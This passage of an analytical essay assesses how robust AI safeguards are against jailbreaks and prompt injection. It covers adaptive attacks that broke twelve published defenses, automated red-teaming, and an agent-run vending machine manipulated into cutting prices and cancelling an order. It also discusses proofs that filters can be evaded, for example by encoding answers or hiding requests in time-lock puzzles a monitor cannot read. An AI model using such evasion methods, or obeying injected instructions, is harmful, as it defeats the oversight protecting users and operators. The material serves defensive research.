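- A jailbreak scores zero for scope if it works on only one action or target, and three if it works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.
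- It scores zero for deployment if an expert has to steer the model throughout, and three if a novice can use it to carry out an automated attack.
- It scores zero for discovery if finding it takes great expense or privileged access, and three if anyone can look it up.

Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores count. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic adds little capability, because criminals already sell that service. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on the framework until the Forum has revised it.

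A shared scale would have made it clearer that the dispute over Fable 5 was about a single criterion, capability gain, but only further testing could have settled it. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated informational, whatever its other scores. The bypass belonged at or near that level if Anthropic was right about what it unlocked, and near the top if the officials were right that it opened the model's full cyber abilities.

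The jailbreak scores also differ from CVSS scores because they depend on what other tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model would behave identically, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

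Software's record also depends on a public catalog of vulnerabilities, the CVE list, and jailbreaks have no equivalent. Cisco Talos, a security research group, warns that CVE data does not capture them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that outsiders who find jailbreaks often lack effective ways to report them. Anthropic opened a reporting program for Fable 5 in July, but forecasters still can't compare the number of jailbreaks across the industry from year to year, even with the flaws they accept in CVE counts.

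### Patching compared with retraining

A good code fix removes a defect. Once a developer has made the standard repair for SQL injection, the attack fails no matter how many times it is tried. An engineer can point to the lines that changed and explain why the attack no longer works. The fix may be incomplete or introduce a new bug, but inspecting the code can reveal that too.

Retraining changes how likely an attack is to succeed. Anthropic's new classifier learns from examples to separate requests that look safe from those that don't, and no particular part of it corresponds to Amazon's technique. If up to 1% of attempts got through, each with the same independent chance, someone who tried 100 times would have up to a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic can investigate accounts that repeatedly set off alarms, and it says that what gets through is of little use to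 an attacker. But these are reasons a remaining weakness may not matter much, and a developer who had removed the defect wouldn't need them.

False alarms have the same cause. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch. A larger margin catches more attacks, but it also blocks more programmers who are only fixing their own code. The correct fix for SQL injection avoids this trade-off because it doesn't depend on judging anyone's intentions. A jailbreak fix is more like a spam filter than a code patch. Spam filters have been useful for decades, but they have never stopped all spam.

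Anthropic's draft severity scale lets reviewers rate a jailbreak as more severe if it exploits a "fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". Sometimes an attacker needs the same ability that makes a model useful, and then there may be no separate defect to remove.

AI developers who host their own models can update safeguards for every user at once. A software patch protects only the customers who install it, and Estonia's cybersecurity authority, RIA, notes in *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities* that attackers were still exploiting flaws known for years. Anthropic runs Fable 5 on servers it controls or rents, so its new classifier could protect every user from the day the model returned. Developers of open-weight models don't have this advantage.

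## Whether the gains survive attackers who adapt

A developer who can update every user's safeguards at once can block a known jailbreak everywhere. Attackers then start on the updated system, and a forecaster needs to know how well it resists attack after they have had time to study it. Attacks are becoming harder, which could mean that the best safeguards are lastingly stronger or that attackers have not caught up yet. A year or two of good test results fits either explanation. Many image defenses also tested well until researchers designed attacks for them between 2017 and 2020.

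### Twelve defenses that failed

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on language models. They attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injection, choosing for each a method they thought would suit it. Most of the defenses had blocked almost every attack in their designers' own tests, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

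The defenses were of four kinds. Some added reminders or markings to the prompt to keep the model on its real task. Some trained the model on examples of known attacks. Some used filters, which are a kind of safety classifier. Others ran a test that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about, to see whether something in the input had taken control of the model.

| Kind of defense | Defenses tested | Success of older or fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
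|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | as low as 1% | 95% or more |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 0% to 28% | 71% for PIGuard, at least 90% for the rest |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | near zero for Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed every time |

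Secrecy gave MELON little protection. The attack succeeded 76% of the time before the researchers took MELON's design into account, and 95% afterward.

By 2020, nearly all designers of image defenses were testing them with adaptive attacks. But designers of language-model defenses mostly returned to testing with fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attacks not adjusted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in the image field a decade earlier.

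Their success rates don't directly measure how hard an attack is. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all. But they also counted queries, and even by that measure, which optimists prefer, these defenses helped little. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defense, their automated search needed a median of 13 queries to find a working attack. Spotlighting raised that to 14. PIGuard raised it to 46, the largest proportional increase for any defense on any of the four models compared. These medians leave out scenarios that the search couldn't break within 800 queries, which made up 29% of the total for PIGuard. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

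The choice of model sometimes mattered more than the added defense. With no defense, the search broke every scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 75% on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Adding Spotlighting to GPT-5 Mini lowered that to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believed a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not show it.

The twelve defenses, all of which failed, are also not a representative sample of defenses in general. Most of the twelve were research designs or small filters, without the account bans and rapid repairs that protect a commercial chatbot. The researchers skipped designs in which an AI agent (a model that acts through other software) settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks could not have worked in most of the chosen scenarios. The sample did not include Anthropic's classifiers or OpenAI's monitors either. The finding that does apply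 to those systems is that a low success rate for attacks older than a defense is very little evidence of how it will hold up against attacks designed for it.

### A crowd against a search program

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same systems, with a first prize of $8,000. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in each of them.

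The comparison favors the humans, because many people tried each scenario while the search ran only once on each, and its results varied a lot between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So in late 2025, one automated attacker was roughly as good as one strong human attacker. A large group of people did better than either, and a chatbot sold to the public has to withstand attacks from a group like that.

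### Why FAR.AI and AISI got different results

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found some in every round of testing. The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks also explains much of this apparent contradiction.

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,500 fixed combinations of mostly public techniques | attacks that the testers could revise as they went |
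| Access | the ordinary paid service | also the monitor's reasoning, the exact policies and the classifiers' decisions |
| System | the version on sale in mid-July 2026 | successive versions up to the launch |
| Time | one pass, with no revision | several rounds, often hours per jailbreak |
| Tasks | questions, with scripted follow-ups at most | also long tasks carried out over many steps |
| Success | works on 75% of the requests in a domain | OpenAI gives no percentage |

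Different definitions of success probably explain little of the gap. FAR.AI and AISI also disagreed about GPT-5.5, and according to The Decoder, AISI's jailbreak of that model worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. A jailbreak that reliable would probably have passed FAR.AI's test too, even though the test was stricter than it looks. FAR.AI's automatic graders missed 11.4% of the successful cyber attacks in a sample that people checked. If they missed the same share throughout, an attack had to work on about 85% of the requests to score 75% (0.75 / 0.886 ≈ 0.85).

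Timing may explain more. Before launching Sol, OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI had reported, and FAR.AI tested the model the week after the launch. AISI's jailbreaks might have failed by then. But AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, so the fixes can't be the whole explanation.

That leaves new attacks and inside access, and the published results can't separate their effects because AISI had both and FAR.AI had neither. FAR.AI did test one kind of skill, using 500 expert-designed attacks. On the two weaker models, these worked mostly where the random ones did. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten pairings of those models with the five domains by how often attacks succeeded, and the expert and random rankings closely matched (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match). On Sol, the expert found no attack that worked. Skill at combining known techniques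 was evidently no longer enough, and an attacker needed to invent a new one or have inside access to the safeguards.

FAR.AI's result therefore indicates that in July 2026, an attacker who relied on public techniques and didn't adapt them to the target was unlikely to find a universal jailbreak in Sol. AISI's result indicates that such jailbreaks existed, and that a skilled team with an inside view could often find one in hours. Neither result shows how long a skilled outsider with an ordinary account would need, although many of the attackers developers worry about fit that description.

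### Automation on both sides

Developers have tried to automate the search for jailbreaks because they want to find them before anyone else does and human testers are expensive. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used over 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip. After repairs, the best attack it found completed none of the test tasks.

AISI's testers often needed only hours. The two efforts may have faced different versions of the safeguards, so the comparison between people and machines is imperfect. Still, human testers were needed despite all that computation. The final score of zero also covers just one attack that OpenAI had already studied, and fixed tests of this kind misled the designers of the twelve defenses.

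GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI uses against prompt injection, is a better answer to that criticism. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that is rewarded when its attack works, while the models it attacks are rewarded for resisting and for finishing the user's task, so both sides keep learning. Mądry and colleagues had set up the same contest for image classifiers, and Nasr and colleagues note that only this kind of training, which searches for new attacks as it goes, had made those classifiers meaningfully robust. Milad Nasr, who led the study of the twelve defenses, also worked on GPT-Red. OpenAI gave GPT-Red about as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent commercial model.

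GPT-Red is a strong attacker. On scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, which were not part of its training, it found more successful attacks against GPT-5.1 than the human competitors had. OpenAI also tested it against an AI-run vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red first practiced on a simulation, then got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

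The crowd may still have an advantage. Wallace and colleagues compared average success rates, and Nasr and colleagues warn that averages make human attackers look weak, because open competitions attract many beginners. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

For the defending model, the results vary a good deal with the test:

- When OpenAI replayed the attacks that people had written for the 2025 competition, none of them worked on GPT-5.6.
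- When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.
- On types of task and strong attacks that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time, depending on the set.

The replayed attacks are the weakest evidence, because they were designed for other models. The 4% figure comes from an adaptive attacker, GPT-Red, and OpenAI measured it without the additional safeguards that protect the model in normal use. But GPT-Red had also supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so the model had already trained against the attacker that tested it. The last set is the best guide to how the model would handle an unfamiliar attack, and the model did clearly worse on it. Some of the model's failures may be grading mistakes, since Wallace and colleagues say that errors and ambiguities in the tests sometimes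 make a perfect score impossible.

Gray Swan's outside test gives some support to OpenAI's low figure. If the 15 attempts behind Gray Swan's 27% figure for Sol were independent and equally likely to work, each would have succeeded about 2% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.26), close to the rate OpenAI found with a different set of attacks.

Training against an automated attacker can fail if the attacker uses too narrow a range of methods. In early experiments with a single defending model, the attackers often settled on one class of attack. OpenAI responded by training GPT-Red against many models with different weaknesses, and it learned to tailor its attacks to each. GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, and less on attacks that take several turns. Most of the evidence that automation produces gains that survive adaptation is therefore about prompt injection, while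 AISI's successful attacks on Sol were jailbreaks.

Attackers can also automate. In February 2026, UK AISI reported an automated method that found universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's test left out such methods, so its result does not apply to attackers who have one. Attackers also don't need a model as specialized as GPT-Red. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 had no special training but roughly matched the human competitors when it had to write an attack without trying it out, and did better when it could query its target.

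Developers keep some advantages over attackers who adapt. They can search for attacks before release, with full knowledge of the safeguards and a great deal of computing power, and they can train on whatever they find. But attackers have more time, because they can keep searching as long as the system is in use, and they need only one success.

### What the attackers' progress implies

Davies, whose team at AISI had been attacking leading models for two years, said in December 2025 that each time defenders made progress, attackers developed more sophisticated methods. He thought developers were still a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries and expected attacks to grow more complex wherever such adversaries kept trying.

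A pessimist can take this as a description of the software trajectory, but an optimist can reply that when attacks have to be more sophisticated, fewer people can produce them. AISI's 40-fold increase fits the optimist's reply, since a public attack was enough to break the earlier system, but an expert had to invent a new one to break the later system. If every advance by defenders stops another group of would-be attackers, safeguards can reduce harm for years without ever being secure.

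The reply applies better to inventing an attack than to using one. Once somebody publishes a sophisticated jailbreak, or a tool that finds jailbreaks automatically, other people can use it without the skill it took to create. The skill required stays high only while new attacks remain private or developers block them soon after they spread. For an open-weight model, one published attack may undo the gain permanently.

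Davies was also describing a team of full-time professionals who often get help from the developers they test. Criminals may not match them. His observation is strong evidence of what determined experts can do, but weaker evidence of how often anyone will.

### A test that could decide the matter

We can't tell from existing results whether defenses are lastingly robust or only temporarily ahead of attackers, because too much changes between tests. A better test would hold four things constant.

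The system's model, classifiers and settings would have to stay the same throughout. At present, even a model's name doesn't identify one system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* distinguishes two versions of Sol in use at the same time, a new one from August and one from July that still ran in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, the company's programming tool.

The comparison would have to give testers the same access to every system. Testing each system once with an ordinary account and once with the inside view AISI had would also show how much of AISI's success came from what OpenAI let it see.

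The testers would have to state in advance how many hours of expert work and how much computing power they will use. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a system is hard to break or was barely tested.

Several teams would then have to attack the system independently, because a single time depends heavily on luck. Suppose that a team is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any hour of work, and that it takes *m* hours on average. The probability that it needs more than *t* hours is

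*P*(*T* > *t*) = e^(−*t*/*m*)

With an average of 7 hours, about 13% of teams would finish within the first hour and about 6% would need more than 20 hours. On the same assumption, if two systems were equally hard to break, the second would still appear at least four times harder in one comparison out of five, and at least 40 times harder in one out of 41. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain AISI's 40-fold increase, but a single pair of tests could easily mislead about a smaller one. With ten teams, the estimated average would typically be off by about a third.

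New teams should then attack the same frozen system a year later, using any methods developed since. Mądry and colleagues' image classifier has in effect been through this test. Years of better attacks barely lowered its accuracy under attack, so its modest robustness was real. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 also used a frozen system, but it lasted only a week, which is too short for attackers to develop new methods.

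A frozen system would be easier to break than the same system in normal use, where the developer can repair flaws and ban accounts. That is a reason to run a second version of the test in which the developer may respond, and to report the two results separately. If the typical time to break the frozen system fell from 40 hours to two within a year, the apparent gain would have existed only because attackers had not yet adapted. A time that stayed near 40 hours would show a real gain, even though attackers could still break the system.

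## Whether a general defense is possible in principle

A frozen system that withstood attacks for a year would show only its own robustness, whereas a proof could settle the question for every system. If a proof showed that attackers can always win, forecasters would hardly need the historical record. Since 2018, researchers have proved several results that support this conclusion, but all depend on assumptions that real systems may not meet. Other researchers have proved that certain defenses work, but only within narrow limits.

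### The geometry of pictures

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, looked for problems on which every possible classifier has adversarial examples. Their argument is easiest to follow on a sphere. Suppose a classifier labels the northern half of a globe "cat" and the southern half "dog". About 10% of the cat half lies within a tenth of a radius of the equator on an ordinary globe, but nearly all of it does on a sphere with 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 picture.

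Redrawing the border doesn't help. An *isoperimetric inequality* is a theorem about how little edge a region of a given size can have, and on a sphere it implies that no border does better than the equator. If a classifier gives a label to at most half the sphere, the part of that region more than a distance *ε* from the border covers at most this share of the sphere:

0.63 × e^(−(*n* − 1)*ε*²/2)

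With *n* = 3,072 dimensions and *ε* = 0.1, that is about one part in seven million. If cat pictures were spread evenly over their half, a small change would be enough to get almost any of them classified as "dog".

Real pictures fill a cube instead, because each input lies between 0 and 1. Shafahi and colleagues measured changes by *Euclidean distance*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all inputs. They proved that a random picture from a class is either mislabeled already or within *ε* of a picture with another label, with probability at least

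1 − *U* × e^(−2π*ε*²) / (2π*ε*)

*U* measures how tightly the pictures in the class cluster, starting at 1 when they are spread evenly over the whole cube. At *ε* = 1, the formula gives 99.97% when *U* is 1, but it guarantees nothing once *U* exceeds about 3,400. A class would pass that limit if its pictures used only half the possible range in 12 of their 3,072 inputs. The limit rises quickly when larger changes are allowed. But most points in the cube look like static, and real photographs cluster so tightly that nobody knows whether the theorem covers them. The theorem also guarantees very little when the attacker can change each pixel only slightly, such as by the usual maximum of 8/255.

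The number of dimensions matters less than the sphere suggests. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels. Ordinary classifiers became easier to fool, but the group proved that the limit on the best possible classifier stays the same once the attacker's changes are scaled to match, so they attributed the added vulnerability to training. They also compared CIFAR-10 with enlarged digits that had almost the same number of inputs, and classifiers were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10. The variety of the pictures seemed to matter more than their size. The group called the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

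Later results are mixed. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a proof that adversarial examples are avoidable when each class occupies a small enough region. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for a common type of image network when its parameters are random. The second result applies to networks before training, so it doesn't limit what training could achieve.

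A related result avoids the assumption about how pictures are distributed by considering random noise added to a single picture. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses an isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise. Suppose the noise in each pixel value has standard deviation *σ*, and a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies. Then at least half of the copies lie within 2.33*σ* of a mislabeled point. This distance is small compared with the noise itself, which has a total size of about 55*σ* for a CIFAR-10 picture. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% raises the limit only to 3.72*σ*. A classifier can therefore be very reliable in random noise and still have errors close by for an attacker to find.

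### The price in accuracy and size

Even if robust classifiers exist, they might have to be less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for an artificial problem with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input contains one strong clue, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak clues, which are random numbers that lean very slightly toward the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each leaning by 0.03, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak clue is almost useless, but the average of all of them gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 can reverse the lean, which makes the average wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong clue, which is either +1 or −1, but a classifier that uses only that clue is right just 95% of the time.

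The trade-off arises because the attacker can make a common case look like a rare one. When the strong clue is right, the attacker reverses the weak clues. The altered input then looks just like an unaltered one that has the opposite label and a wrong strong clue. A very accurate classifier relies on the weak clues in such cases, so it gets the altered input wrong. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an error rate of *δ* on ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19*δ*, where 19 is 0.95/0.05. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can therefore be right on at most 19% of attacked ones. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate on both ordinary and attacked inputs.

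Critics have questioned both the example and its relevance. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack doesn't always produce proper adversarial examples. If the strong clue was already wrong, reversing the weak clues leaves all the evidence pointing to the other label, so the classifier's new answer is arguably reasonable. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that pictures from different classes in standard image collections were rarely close enough to force a trade-off, and concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

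The CIFAR-10 leaderboard supports the critics, since the latest record-holder loses only about one percentage point of ordinary accuracy. However, Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They noted that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks may get some of their accuracy from fragile clues and lose that accuracy when trained to ignore those clues.

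The price might also be size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered networks that fit *n* training examples with *d* dimensions each. They measured smoothness by a number *L*, the most that the output can change for each unit of change in the input. A network with a low *L* resists small changes. For a network with *p* parameters, they proved that *L* must be at least roughly

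√(*nd*/*p*)

Fitting *n* examples takes only about *n* parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about *nd*, where *d* is the input dimension. Suppose the labels are partly random. A smooth function in high dimensions has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the chance that any one function with Lipschitz constant *L* matches all *n* labels is at most about e^(−*nd*/*L*²). A network with *p* parameters can represent roughly e^*p* different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if *p* is at least about *nd*/*L*².

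The proof requires noisy labels, parameters of reasonable size and data that are spread out in the right way. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that about *n* parameters may be enough if the data are not spread out that way. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists later extensions of the law, including one that covers the measures of error commonly used to train classifiers.

Robustness is possible even where the law holds. Bubeck and Sellke describe a smooth function that fits typical data with *n*(*d* + 1) parameters, which meets the law's requirement. They estimate that a good robust network for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this "highly speculative". The robust networks of the time had between 100 million and a billion. If the estimate is right, the poor record with images is partly due to networks that were too small.

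### Behaviors that keep some probability

For language models, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt will bring the behavior out. They described the model's output *P* as a mixture of a badly behaved component *P*₋ and a well-behaved one *P*₊:

*P* = *α* *P*₋ + (1 − *α*) *P*₊

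The weight *α* may be tiny at first, but it changes with the prompt. Text that *P*₋ would be much more likely to produce than *P*₊ shifts the weight toward *P*₋. Each such sentence multiplies the odds by about e^*β*, where *β* measures how different the two components are. The number of sentences needed is at most

(1/*β*) × (ln(1/*α*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4)

where *ε* is how close the model's behavior must come to that of *P*₋. Because the formula uses the logarithm of 1/*α*, making bad behavior much rarer gives little protection. Experiments on Meta's Llama models suggested values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/*α*) and 5 to 20 for *β*. With values of 18 and 5, and *ε* = 0.01, the formula gives 4.8 sentences. Making the bad component a million times less likely raises that only to 7.6.

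Wolf and colleagues estimated that *β* was five times larger in a chat model than in the same model before refusal training. They conjecture that this training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to bring out.

The theorem doesn't apply if *α* is exactly zero. Developers are in effect trying to achieve this for dangerous knowledge when they leave dangerous material out of the training data. The theorem also assumes that a language model's two components stay distinct however long the prompt becomes. The experiments concerned attitudes such as agreeableness. The theorem covers only the next sentence the model writes, which is much less than reliable help with a complicated task. Most important for deployed systems, the proof concerns a model on its own, with no classifier monitoring the conversation and nobody closing suspicious accounts.

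### The limits of filters

The best-defended chatbots depend heavily on safety classifiers, so proofs about filters bear more directly on them. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, began with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior falls into a forbidden category. No filter can therefore identify every harmful program that a chatbot might write. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they think the problem is still difficult in practice and cite virus detection as an example.

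Their other proof covers answers of limited length. If a model can encode its answer in any way a user requests, and the user can decode it, then any harmless-looking text might encode a harmful answer. A filter that has only the text and not the code must block everything or allow everything. This conclusion depends on what information the filter is given. Anthropic's newer classifiers process the request together with the answer, so they may detect an instruction to use a code. A filter can also block text that it can't interpret, though this would block some harmless answers too. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and rely on measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

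Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to show that a filter can fail because it has less computing power than the model. Their main proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make but can't be opened without a long computation. A harmful request locked in such a puzzle can be made to look like an ordinary prompt. The model has time to open the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't detect it. This formalizes the worry that an attacker might talk to a model in a language its monitor doesn't understand.

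The proof shows only that some models can't be protected in this way. Ball and colleagues had to construct a model that searches for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them. They accept that this behavior is contrived, but reply that flaws in cryptography often look artificial until somebody exploits them. In 2016, for example, attackers stole over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network using a weakness that had seemed only theoretical.

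Ball and colleagues also proved that it can be infeasible for a filter to judge a model's answers, even if the filter runs longer than the model. But that proof assumes a kind of harm that the filter can't recognize from the text of the answer. They conclude that developers can't make a model safe with filters that have no access to its internals. Anthropic's linear probe has that access, so the proof doesn't rule it out.

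The most recent of these results has the most sweeping title and perhaps the narrowest application. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, considered a "wrapper" that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. They proved that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

- It is *continuous*, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
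- It makes every prompt safe.

If each prompt has a danger score and counts as safe below 0.5, the wrapper must leave prompts with scores of 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because its output can't jump suddenly as the prompt changes, it must also leave unchanged the prompt they approach, which has a score of exactly 0.5 and so isn't safe. A borderline prompt may do little harm, but Bhatt and colleagues also proved that clearly unsafe prompts get through if danger rises steeply enough near the border.

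A computer has checked the proofs, so the doubt is about whether they apply to real safeguards. Bhatt and colleagues give classifiers that flag suspicious prompts as an example of the defenses they study, but they later exclude classifiers that block requests, because blocking is a sudden jump and the proof assumes continuity. They also exclude filters on answers, changes to the model itself and systems that refuse some safe requests. The safeguards on Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol include several of these. A version of the proof that doesn't assume continuity shows that a complete defense must sometimes turn different prompts into the same one. That isn't much of a drawback, since developers want many harmful requests to get the same refusal.

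### What can be guaranteed

For images, researchers can prove that some attacks will fail. The best-known method is *randomized smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and takes the most common label as the answer. If the noise has size *σ*, the top label has probability *p*₁ and the runner-up has probability *p*₂, no change smaller than this Euclidean distance can alter the answer:

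*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose *σ* is 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies are labeled "cat" and 10% "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so

*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

A small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The worst case is a flat border between "cat" and "dog". If 10% of the cloud lies beyond such a border, the border is 0.64 from the cloud's center. The geometry that limits classifiers in noise therefore also provides a guarantee.

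The guarantee means only that the answer won't change, so the answer may still be wrong. Calculating the guarantee requires estimating the probabilities from thousands of noisy copies. A change of size 0.64 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture alters each input value by only about 3/255, so the guarantee doesn't cover the usual limit of 8/255.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that holds up to a given distance. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a distance of 0.5. Carlini and others raised this to 71% in 2022 by removing the noise with an image-generating model before classifying, and later work may have gone further. A change of that size, spread evenly over a typical ImageNet picture, alters each input by about a third of one brightness level. Still, no attack of the kind these guarantees cover can ever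 break them, and the history of software patches and jailbreak fixes does not undermine them.

A certificate needs an exact description of the attacks it covers. Rando and colleagues argue that certification doesn't carry over to chatbots because nobody has such a description for them.

Prompt injection offers more hope, because a designer can limit what a system does even if the model inside it is fooled. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), works as follows:

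1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. Ordinary software runs the plan and records where every piece of data came from.
3. A second language model reads untrusted material, such as emails, and extracts what the plan needs. It can't take any actions itself.
4. Before an action such as sending a file, the software checks whether its rules allow data from that source to go to that recipient.

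CaMeL limits the damage an injection can do, but it doesn't make the model harder to fool. Suppose a recruiter asks a system that uses CaMeL to score job applications and email her the results. A hidden line in one CV can't make the system send the other applications to a stranger, because the plan contains no such step and the CV can't add one. The second model still has to read the CV, though, so the hidden line might cause it to give the candidate a high score.

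The design also makes agents somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for AI agents, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL works less well when the right next step depends on a document's contents. Someone must also write the rules, and frequent requests for approval may lead users to click "yes" without reading. Nasr and colleagues left designs of this type out of their attack on twelve defenses, so their results are not evidence against CaMeL.

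This is also why SQL injection had a cleaner fix, as David C argued. A database never needs to run a name typed into a form as a command, so it loses no useful function when names are separated from commands. An assistant, however, often has to act on what it reads. If a user asks it to follow the directions in an email, no strict separation of instructions from data can block every malicious email and still let the assistant do what the user asked.

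### What developers expect

Developers no longer promise complete robustness. In its account of the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic wrote that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". The company expected people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and said it aimed to find and fix the major ones before malicious actors could use them. OpenAI has called jailbreaks an endemic problem.

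These companies know their own safeguards better than anyone, and an admission of this kind doesn't help them sell a product, but it does lower the standard by which customers and regulators judge them. The admission is also a forecast, and since no proof covers a whole commercial system, such forecasts have to rest largely on the record of past attacks.

### Human perception as a counterexample

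Human vision is the usual reason for believing that robust classifiers are possible. People can name the object in a photograph after an attacker has changed every pixel by 8/255, so the geometry of images doesn't rule out a system that does the same. Tsipras and colleagues point out, however, that people score lower than machines on some image tests. Machines may do better by using fragile clues that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that robustness is compatible with good accuracy, but perhaps not with the highest possible accuracy.

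People are also susceptible to adversarial images. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that pictures altered to fool several neural networks also misled people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues reported that such changes slightly influenced people's choices even when they had longer to look. These effects are far smaller than the ones attackers achieve on networks, but nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, or copy one and try a million pictures on it. Human vision has therefore faced only weak attacks by the standards of this field, and the designers of many image defenses wrongly took success against weak attacks as evidence that their defenses worked.

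For language, people are a much less encouraging example. Fraudsters talk employees into sending money and revealing passwords, even though the employees understand language and know that fraud exists. Banks train their staff to spot fraud, but they also limit how much one employee can transfer without a colleague's approval. The limit is more like CaMeL than a perfect filter, and it works without requiring anyone to be impossible to fool.

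## Whether robustness comes with capability or has to be built separately

No proof establishes how robust AI systems can become, so forecasters have to extrapolate from past gains, and to do that they need to know what produced them. If robustness is a by-product of the capability that models gain from more data and computing power, it should keep rising as long as capability does. If developers have to build robustness against one kind of attack at a time, it will improve against the attacks they work on and stay weak against others. Most of the evidence favors a view between these two, that capability makes robustness training more effective but doesn't replace it.

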